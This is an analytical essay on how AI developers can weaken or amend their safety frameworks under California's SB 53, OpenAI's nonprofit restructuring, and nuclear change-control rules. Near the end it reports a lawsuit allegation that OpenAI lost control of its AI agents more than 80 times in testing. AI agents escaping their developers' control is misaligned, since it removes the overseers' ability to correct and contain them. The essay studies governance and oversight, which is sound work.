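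The duty to comply seems to cover a framework's amendment procedure as well. If a developer's framework promises 60 days' notice before any threshold is raised, and its board raises one overnight, the developer has broken a rule that the state can enforce. The imperial statute in *Trethowan* had a similar effect, but California's SB 53 is weaker because it penalizes the breach without declaring the new text invalid. A developer can also avoid this constraint by promising no notice at all. Still, a developer that wanted its commitments to be believed could now write a demanding amendment procedure and have the state enforce it.

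A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any developer that the main duties cover, although the Act leaves open how to count violations when a breach lasts for weeks. The embarrassment of a state lawsuit may deter a company more. In Lohmann's terms, California has put some of the consequences of breaking a rule outside the company's control, but only if the company breaks the rule without amending it first.

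The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act does not define "material modification". Raising T is plainly material, while correcting a spelling mistake is not. The harder cases resemble Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more kinds of insider from a security standard, which it described as a minor revision to a footnote. A company that made such a change to its legal framework would be the first to judge whether the change was material, and if it decided the change was not, it would publish no justification for anyone to dispute. A sensible test would be whether the new text allows the company to do something with a model that the old text prohibited, which even a change to a footnote can easily do.

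### A rule weakened the day before a release

Suppose a developer's framework forbids it to release a model above T until outside experts have tried and failed to bypass the model's filter. On 1 March 2027, the board votes that tests by the company's own staff will be enough. The company announces nothing and leaves the old text on its website. On 2 March, it releases a model above T that only its staff have tested. On 31 March, 30 days after the vote, it publishes the new text and its reasons.

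The company only just met the 30-day deadline for publishing. It is less clear whether it complied with its framework on 2 March. The company would argue that the board had already replaced the old rule, and that a 30-day allowance makes sense only if a new text can take effect before it is published. The Attorney General could reply that the legislature described a single document, which the company writes, obeys and publishes, so the text on the website was binding until a new one replaced it there, and the release was therefore a breach.

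Both readings are reasonable. The company's reading fits the 30-day allowance better, but it would leave outsiders unable to know on a given day which rules a developer had to follow. The Attorney General's reading therefore fits the purpose of the Act better.

The transparency report, due by 2 March, would cause the company more trouble because it must cover the involvement of outside evaluators. An honest report would show that none had tested the filter, and readers could compare this with the framework on the website. If the company wrote only that it had followed its framework, readers would assume it meant the published version. The statement would arguably be misleading, and directors who had changed the rule the day before would struggle to show that it was reasonable. The report may therefore expose a late change sooner than the 30-day rule does, although the Act requires only summaries,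 which a company can keep short.

The result depends heavily on the order in which the company acts.

| Order of events | Did it comply with its framework? | Did it publish the change in time? | Could its launch report mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weaker rule and its reasons on day 0, releases on day 1 | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Adopts the weaker rule privately on day 0, releases on day 1, publishes on day 30 | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if it claims compliance without mentioning the change |
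| Releases on day 0, adopts the weaker rule on day 1, publishes on day 30 | No | Yes | Yes, if it claims compliance |

The developers in the first and last rows release the same model with the same untested filter, so they expose the public to the same risk. They also end up with the same rule. Only the first has obeyed the law, because a company must follow the version of its rules in force at the time. A company whose staff overlook a rule and then admit it therefore faces more legal risk than one whose lawyers arrange a vote to change the rule just before launch.

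Enforcing the order of these steps still helps. Directors who must vote before a launch, knowing they will have to publish a reason, may refuse or ask for more tests. If they publish the change first, employees and governments can object before the model is released. Reasons published on day 30 come too late for that, because customers may already have built the model into their products, and if the company has put the weights online, it cannot get them back.

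### One document for the law and another for the company's aims

A developer can avoid this argument about dates by putting the rule only in a separate, voluntary policy and not in its legal framework. It can then say that releasing the model did not breach the document the state enforces. Anthropic and OpenAI both divide their commitments between two such documents.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The company was the first major AI developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it would use the framework to meet its legal duties and keep the Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary safety policy". It also praised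 the law for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

Two months later Anthropic openly abandoned its voluntary policy's commitment to pause and gave reasons. But by Anthropic's own division of the documents, SB 53 did not require it to disclose the change or explain it.

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under California law. The new framework differs from the older Preparedness Framework in several ways.

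| | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Models it covers | Released models and, for some risks, internal ones | Released models, and models still in development if they may be Critical |
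| Response to excessive risk | No release until OpenAI has reduced the risk enough | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical |
| Who considers a change | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Ireland, for oversight | The chief executive or a delegate, who decides |

The legal document is weaker in only some respects. It covers much smaller disasters, and in it OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the Attorney General would find that promise hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable and relies on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. OpenAI also writes that it "may" consult outside experts, so it could consult none without breaching the framework.

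There are good reasons to keep a company's voluntary safety policy separate from the document the state can enforce. One is that the law and the companies use the same words differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as human extinction or the destabilisation of society, while California's definition starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. Another is that companies may promise less if every promise can lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching its Roadmap goal on red-teaming, so a cautious lawyer would have removed that goal from an enforceable document.

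Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, nevertheless complained that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative to its main policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages the risks of using its own models. Calvin's point is that a company can describe its approach without setting a rule it could later break. In a public reply, Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

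The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave goals and experiments out of a company's legal framework, but a poor reason to leave out firm prohibitions. The company can still repeal a prohibition in the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and some reasons within 30 days. It gives up only the freedom to break the rule before repealing it. A company willing to tell the public that it will never release a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard should be willing to give up that freedom.

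Companies can use one document for more than one legal regime. METR (2025) drafted an example framework that combines California's requirements with the European Union's and marks the source of each part.

The law may also apply to a company's voluntary policy, and limit changes to it, more than the division between voluntary and legal documents suggests. California defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both arguably fit that description. The Attorney General could argue that a company's voluntary and legal documents form one framework. OpenAI has made this argument easier by writing that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and by referring readers of the legal document to an appendix of the voluntary one. The companies would answer that the Act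 requires one framework and that they have identified which document it is.

Even if the companies are right, the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that secretly decided to ignore a promise but left it on its website could be violating the ban. The ban would not stop the company from publicly withdrawing the promise.

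### Rules in Europe and New York, and a federal proposal

European law gives companies less freedom in how they revise their frameworks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company can weaken its framework only as far as that duty allows. The Code of Practice, which companies sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also requires them to assess their frameworks at least once a year and record how and why they have changed them. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update.

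In the invented example, the AI Office would receive the weaker rule by 8 March, more than three weeks before California's deadline but six days after the release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching the Act itself. OpenAI also promises in its legal framework to draw up a remediation plan if it finds it has not adhered to the Code, but it makes no equivalent promise about SB 53.

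New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version treats frameworks much as California's law does, but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. A developer that weakened its rule just before a launch could make much the same arguments in New York as in California.

A federal law could replace parts of these state laws. Congress had not passed one by October 2026, when Anthropic was showing legislators its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require periodic outside evaluation, which California had dropped. Developers could pay their evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, and the department could ask a federal judge to halt the model.

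Developers would also have to publish safety plans under the draft. But it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A developer cannot repeal SB 53 as it can its own framework, but it can lobby for a federal law that displaces the state law.

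Amodei has since called for a federal minimum that would let states pass stricter rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, in the same proposal, he argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. That is a good reason to want more than SB 53, which lets any company retreat as long as it amends its written rules first.

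### When people have already relied on the old promise

American consumer law is stricter about changed promises in one respect. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, brought a case on this point against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses. Gateway's privacy policy had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and to notify them of any material change in how it used that information.

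In April 2003 Gateway began renting the information to marketers, including the ages and sexes of customers' children. In June it rewrote the policy to permit this, without notifying existing customers, and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. The FTC charged Gateway with deception, for breaking the original promise and for failing to notify people of the change. The FTC also charged that applying the new policy to old information was unfair in itself. Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreeing not to share the older information without those customers' express consent.

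Gateway's April rentals breached the policy then in force, just as a developer would breach its own rule by going ahead with a release before its board had changed that rule. Under SB 53's approach, Gateway could have avoided the breach by rewriting the policy in March. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau explained that a company may change the rules, but not after the game has been played. Under the FTC's approach, an earlier rewrite would have helped only with new customers.

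The FTC distinguished prospective changes, which apply only to what people do after they have had a chance to learn of them, from retroactive changes, which alter the terms of something people have already done. A parent who buys a reading course in July can read July's policy and shop elsewhere if she dislikes it. A parent who typed in her daughter's age in January cannot take the information back, so a notice in June leaves her no choice. American law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Retroactive changes often meet the condition that people cannot reasonably avoid the harm.

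In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI, warning companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start training AI on customers' data and disclose this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms of service. The warning is guidance, not a new rule, but it follows directly from *Gateway Learning*. If a hospital gave an AI company records on the understanding that the company would not train on them, the company may offer different terms for next year's records, but it needs the hospital's agreement before training on the records it already has.

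A similar distinction would help with some changes to safety frameworks. Suppose a bank signs a two-year contract with a developer partly because of the rule about S. The developer could keep following the rule for the bank until the contract ends, or let the bank leave without penalty. Employees' reliance is harder to undo, but the developer could offer compensation to those who joined because of the rule and resigned over the change.

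The distinction helps least with the strangers whom a safety rule is mainly meant to protect. A company can apply a new data policy only to new customer data, but a model released under a new safety rule can also endanger people who were alive under the old one. Because these people cannot go elsewhere, even a change that applies only to future models can expose them to harm they cannot reasonably avoid, which is the feature that made Gateway's conduct unfair.

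## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the consent needed to change it

OpenAI made one set of promises that it could not withdraw on its own. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a charity, and a state's attorney general can go to court on behalf of the people a charity exists to benefit. When OpenAI's leaders decided in 2024 to change its structure, they had to negotiate with the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, and California, where it operates. The attorneys general changed the outcome considerably, but OpenAI still escaped some of its original limits.

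### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's founding document says its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and excludes private gain. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which former employees, lawyers and nonprofit groups sent to the two attorneys general, the charity raised $130.5 million from donors, but by 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions for computing power, and only investors would provide that much.

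The OpenAI charity created a commercial subsidiary to take investors' money. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the charity's mission ahead of profit. Investors could earn only up to a cap, and any profit above the cap belonged to the charity. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. If OpenAI ever built AGI, the charity would decide what to do with it.

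OpenAI's leaders set limits on themselves because they expected investors' money to tempt them away from the company's mission. In 2019 they wrote that they were committed to the mission "regardless of how the world evolves". In May 2023 the chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that these limits kept OpenAI focused on its mission. In December 2024 the company proposed removing most of them.

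### Who can release a charity from its purpose

The owners of an ordinary company can usually agree to change its purpose, but a charity has no owners. Its directors have a legal duty to use its assets for its stated purpose, so they cannot release the assets from that purpose just by voting. The open letter cites Delaware authority that an act posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is beyond the charity's legal powers.

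Under charity law, Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries and enforces the duty on their behalf. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California law similarly requires the state's attorney general to supervise charitable assets, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere.

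Both officials eventually agreed not to object to OpenAI's plan. Their agreement was not a ruling that the plan was lawful, but without it OpenAI risked a lawsuit from the two officials, who had the clearest right to bring one.

### From the first plan to the final deal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan emerged. OpenAI announced the details in December. The subsidiary would run the whole business and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The charity would own shares in the subsidiary and pay for work in health care, education and science.

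The charity might have become very rich under this plan, but it would have lost control over the development of AI. The attorneys general would have lost most of their influence, because they supervise a charity's directors, not a company's.

By April 2025, Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, was already suing its leaders for turning a charity into a business. On 9 April, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). According to CalMatters, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity, and cited the health insurer Blue Cross of California as a precedent. The signatories of an open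 letter dated 17 April argued that no amount of money could serve the charity's purpose as well as control over a leading AI company.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Delaware credits this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also confirmed in the announcement that it would abolish the profit cap. It said the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did in a world with many AGI companies.

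This reason is weaker than it sounds. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors will never reach the cap, so keeping it costs them little. If they might reach it, the cap still serves its purpose. OpenAI's better argument was that ordinary shares make it easier to raise money. Someone with no stake in the company could accept that, but would want to know what the charity received in exchange.

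Keeping "control" might also have meant little unless the directors' duties changed too. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that a controlling shareholder can usually do little more than elect and dismiss directors. If the law required directors to balance the mission against profit, the charity could dismiss a board that chose profit, but the new directors would have the same duty and might make the same choice.

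The attorneys general obtained that change for part of the business. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) on 27 October, and Jennings announced her decision the next day, when OpenAI completed the restructuring. Directors of the new company, OpenAI Group, must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework would allow it, and the committee's chair cannot be a director of the company.

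### What outside consent changed

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the first plan and the final deal. The officials' documents confirm the main safeguards it lists for the final deal.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Manages the commercial arm | Has a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
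| Place of the mission | Ahead of profit in every decision | Balanced against profit at best | Ahead of profit on safety and security |
| Attorneys general | Oversee the business through the charity | Have no oversight of the business | Oversee the charity's remaining powers and can enforce the deal |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Not mentioned; cap reportedly to go | Uncapped |
| AGI | Reserved for the charity | Not reserved for the charity | Not reserved for the charity |
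| Charity's financial interest | About 2% and all profit above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the company when the deal closed, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent. The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

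Compared with the December 2024 plan, the deal shows that requiring outside consent worked. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against that plan, called the result a substantial improvement. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose.

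The charity lost a great deal compared with the 2019 structure. That structure is a fairer baseline than OpenAI's first proposal because it is what the charity had when the talks began. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, likens the company to a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half. If people judge the outcome against the first proposal, a party that wants to loosen its own rule can make almost any outcome look moderate by asking for too much. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this deliberately, but its first proposal still made the outcome look more moderate.

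Even so, the charity may have received a fair price for what it gave up. Suppose investors' caps totalled $1 trillion, and ignore the charity's small direct stake. If the business is eventually worth $500 billion, the charity gets 26 per cent, or $130 billion, under the new terms, instead of nothing under the old ones. If it is worth $4 trillion, the charity gets about $1 trillion instead of $3 trillion. The new terms are better for the charity if the business is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it is worth more. The charity would therefore lose most if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, which is the outcome the cap was meant for.

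The real caps may be much lower or higher. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps or the full terms of the warrant. Jennings hired a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the deal, so officials may have had better figures, but the public cannot check the exchange. The coalition also worries that a warrant tied to rapid growth gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, even when its safety committee is deciding whether to delay a model.

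### How firmly the deal binds OpenAI

Under the California agreement, the Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control, or a material reduction in its special rights as a shareholder. His office can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. It has no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court. OpenAI must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum period for that notice.

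OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, which protects it better than most safety frameworks, since a company can replace those without outside consent. But the Foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board can decide to give them up. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, and the directors would still have to justify it as serving the mission.

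The agreement also leaves OpenAI free to rewrite its Preparedness Framework without telling either attorney general. If the company raised a threshold too high, the safety committee could still block a release, provided its members were willing.

Their willingness matters because seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that when the company needs the Foundation's approval, most of the people deciding are the company's own directors. The California agreement requires them to take annual training on their duties to each board, which may remind them of this conflict of interest but cannot eliminate it.

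The agreement gave the Foundation a year to appoint a second director who sat only on its own board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, records that the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Two finance executives had joined both boards in July, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now served on both. The review concludes that OpenAI met the agreement's minimum requirement but not its intent. That seems fair, but the review goes too far in claiming that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The agreement entitles the Foundation to the staff and resources it reasonably needs from the company, and lets the Foundation decide whether to ask for them.

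Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote, the holdings at closing would let them do this over the Foundation's objection, but only with Microsoft's support. The Foundation could then appoint replacements, so shareholders could more easily punish a director who put safety first than choose a successor.

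Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, which is evidence against that claim, but he was back within days. So a board with full legal control may still be unable to use it when employees and investors side with management.

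### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk sued to reverse the restructuring. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he also asked for Altman's removal and for more than $130 billion to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no commitment that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a commercial arm himself. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding.

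The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that Musk had three years to bring a claim, and he said he would appeal. His defeat shows how hard it can be for a donor to enforce a purpose that a charity departs from gradually, since little may have changed early on and the deadline to sue may pass before the change is obvious.

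On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company over the July attack on Hugging Face. He used California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to businesses with no charitable parent, so the suit does not test the 2025 agreement. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI answered that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

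### Consent that depends on the company's information

The lawsuit bears on the 2025 deal because it concerns what OpenAI tells the official who supervises it. In the agreement, Bonta's office said it was relying "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and promises. OpenAI's senior staff were to meet the office every quarter and keep it informed about operations. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta now alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

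No court has tested these allegations yet, and they concern events after the deal. But if an attorney general with subpoena powers cannot get a full account of past incidents, he will find it even harder to judge in 21 days whether a complicated change to the company's structure serves the public.

The officials who consent may also want things that the beneficiaries do not need. OpenAI's first promise in its agreement with California is to keep its headquarters in the state, which does nothing for most of humanity. The preamble praises the company's jobs and tax revenue. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general therefore has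 reasons not to drive a company away, although Bonta's decision to sue OpenAI a year later suggests that these reasons are not always decisive.

Consent can still help when the official giving it has limited information and mixed motives. Jennings and Bonta did not need to know the exact value of the profit cap to see that the December 2024 plan removed the charity from decisions about AI. They had more trouble with questions of degree, such as how much equity would compensate for the cap or how independent a director must be. The agreement leaves the decision on independence to the company's own board.

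Bonta's promise in the California agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so he could in principle withdraw it if the company did leave any out. He would first have to discover the omission, and then persuade a court to undo the restructuring after investors had bought shares in reliance on it.

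## Nuclear plants and medical software, where operators may make some changes without approval

Two attorneys general could spend a year on OpenAI's restructuring because companies rarely change their structure. No official could give the same attention to every new test, filter or security procedure at an AI company. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because reactor operators constantly replace valves, computer programs and procedures, and requiring approval for each change would long delay safe improvements. So the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, lets operators make a change on their own if it passes a general test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a newer method for AI software, in which the maker and the agency agree in advance on a list of changes.

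### Eight criteria for changing a nuclear plant

The NRC's general test is in its regulation 10 CFR 50.59. Under it, an operator compares each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and explains how it would withstand the accidents its designers considered. The operator writes this report and must keep it up to date, and the NRC relied on it when licensing the plant.

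The operator first screens a proposed change to see whether it could affect anything the report relies on. Suppose the report assumes that an emergency cooling pump reaches full speed in ten seconds. Installing an identical pump counts as maintenance, so the rule does not apply. Switching to a pump that takes twelve seconds might affect how the plant responds to an accident, so the operator has to evaluate the change.

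The evaluation applies eight criteria. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online copy of the rule, an operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report analyses;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions;
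3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make a different type of accident possible;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal casing around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to show the plant is safe.

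The operator needs a licence amendment for any change that meets at least one criterion, and for any change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence.

The slower pump would leave the fuel without cooling for two more seconds in an accident. If the operator calculates that this would barely increase the release of radioactive material and that the fuel would stay within its design limit, it can install the pump. If the fuel would exceed the limit, the operator has to apply for an amendment. The NRC then reviews the change, and members of the public can request a hearing.

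An operator that makes a change without approval must write down why none of the criteria applies. It must keep its records of physical changes for as long as it holds the licence, and send the NRC a summary of each evaluation at least every 24 months.

The first four criteria allow small increases in risk. Before 1999, operators needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" (quoted in Federal Register, 1999). Taken literally, this covered increases too small to measure. The NRC relaxed the rule through a public rulemaking, after disagreeing with the industry about what it required. The new rule does not specify how large a minimal increase can be.

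Small increases can add up, because the operator compares each change with a report that already includes the earlier ones. If operators treated any increase below 10 per cent as minimal, ten successive increases of 9 per cent would make an accident about 2.4 times as frequent. The seventh criterion gives some protection, because its limits stay fixed however many changes the operator makes.

The eighth criterion covers the calculations rather than the plant, because an operator could otherwise make a change look safer by choosing a more favourable computer program. The operator may adjust part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, but may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended application. AI developers face no such restriction, so Anthropic could replace the autonomy tests named in its policy without approval from anyone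 outside the company.

### Emergency plans and the no-reduction test

The eight criteria do not apply where the NRC has written more specific ones for a particular kind of change. Emergency plans, which set out how an operator would warn the public, measure radiation and call in staff, have their own rule in section 50.54(q). An operator may change its plan without approval only if its analysis shows that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness and the plan still meets the NRC's standards for emergency planning. A change reduces effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to perform one of the plan's functions in a radiological emergency.

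This test makes no exception for minimal reductions. Suppose a plan promises that six radiation technicians will arrive within an hour, and the operator wants to promise four. The operator can make the change without approval if new automatic monitors do the work of the other two. It cannot justify the change by arguing that the loss would rarely matter. It seems that it also could not offset the loss with louder sirens, because the definition applies to each function separately.

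The same idea applies to safety rules that companies write for themselves. A company may change its rule without approval only if the new rule protects the same people at least as well from every danger the old one covered, and still meets a minimum set by someone else. In the weapons filter example, the developer could replace its team of outside experts with an equally skilled outside team, but not with its own staff.

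Whether a change is allowed can depend on which test is used. If Anthropic was right that excluding more kinds of insider from its security standard hardly affected the risk, that change might pass the nuclear plant's test, which allows a minimal increase in risk. It would fail a test that allows no reduction in protection, because the standard now required protection against fewer thieves.

Some worthwhile corrections, such as raising a threshold that was plainly too low, would also fail a strict test. This does little harm at a nuclear plant, because an operator whose change fails the test can ask the NRC to approve it anyway. An AI company has nobody to ask, so it would have to either keep the mistaken rule or persuade itself that the correction reduces nobody's protection.

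### New steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison ran two reactors at San Onofre, on the coast north of San Diego. Each had two steam generators, which are heat exchangers about 20 metres tall. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes in the generator and boils the water around them. The tubes also help keep radioactive material inside the plant. By 2004 the generators were wearing out, and Edison planned to replace all four at an expected cost of about $680 million.

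The new generators were heavier than the old ones and had 9,727 tubes each instead of 9,350. Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it would install them under the general test, according to an investigation by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). The project changed some technical specifications, and the NRC approved those amendments in June 2009. Edison concluded that the rest needed no approval and finished installing the generators in February 2011.

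On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of Unit 3's new generators leaked. Very little radioactivity escaped, and Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at one two-millionth of the yearly limit. But Edison then found that more than 100 tubes in the generators had worn against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. Edison had already shut Unit 2 for refuelling, and later proposed running it at no more than 70 per cent power for 150 days. Neither reactor restarted, and in June 2013 Edison announced that both would close permanently.

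Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which built the generators, found that its computer models had miscalculated the flow of steam and water around the tubes. Conditions were harsher than the designers expected, and the supports could not stop the tubes from vibrating.

### What Edison's screening left out

In its screening, Edison identified three changes that needed evaluation, all to methods of analysis. It therefore marked the first seven criteria as not applicable and answered "no" to the eighth. The NRC Office of the Inspector General compared the screening with the safety report and found at least 14 changes of method that Edison had not listed.

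Some of those changes may not have needed an evaluation, but nobody could tell, because the rule requires a written record only of changes that an operator evaluates. When the office asked the NRC in 2014 whether Edison should have listed the 14 changes, the agency replied that it didn't have the information to say.

American operators screen about 475 changes per reactor each year and go on to evaluate only about five. At that rate, San Onofre's two reactors would have produced roughly 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations in the three years between inspections. The team that inspected the plant in 2009 looked at eight evaluations and 15 changes that Edison had screened out. It therefore saw about a quarter of the evaluations but only around half a per cent of the decisions not to evaluate. Operators have the most freedom in those decisions and leave the least evidence of them.

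The team did include the steam generators in its sample, and it found nothing wrong. The inspector who reviewed them was on about his second inspection of this kind. He had come to it straight from college, spent two or three days on the documents, and later told investigators that more training would have helped. More experienced NRC staff who read the documents after the leak found that they contained unsupported conclusions. One said he would have told Edison that its paperwork was inadequate.

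An NRC inspector noticed that the safety report had never described how the designers of the original generators modelled the flow of steam and water. The eighth criterion covers only departures from methods described in the report, so it did not apply to the calculation that went wrong. NRC staff also found that Edison had made many changes to the steam generators over 25 years without recording them in the report. The NRC might have noticed earlier, but over ten years its staff had documented only two reviews of the six updates that Edison sent.

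### Whether Edison needed permission

NRC officials disagreed about whether Edison had needed an amendment. A former deputy head of the regional office thought, with hindsight, that it had, and said the NRC would never have approved the design. The acting head of the agency's reactor office said he could not tell because of possible gaps in the screening. In October 2015, responding to a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, the agency gave its final ruling in NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*. It found that Edison's conclusion that it needed no amendment had been consistent with the rule. The agency had already cited Edison for a minor documentation failure and, more seriously, for failing to check the generators' design.

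Part of that ruling depends on a generous reading of the rule. Edison had replaced one computer program for calculating stress with another, which the rule allows only if the NRC has approved the new program for the "intended application". In 2012, inspectors accepted the change because other plants had used the program in "similar applications". The NRC's regional office later defended the decision by pointing to Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas that had used the program to study burst pipes. Two of the agency's experts thought the inspectors should not have closed the matter. Regulators can reinterpret rules too, and a strict reading here would have embarrassed the NRC because its inspectors had already passed Edison's evaluation.

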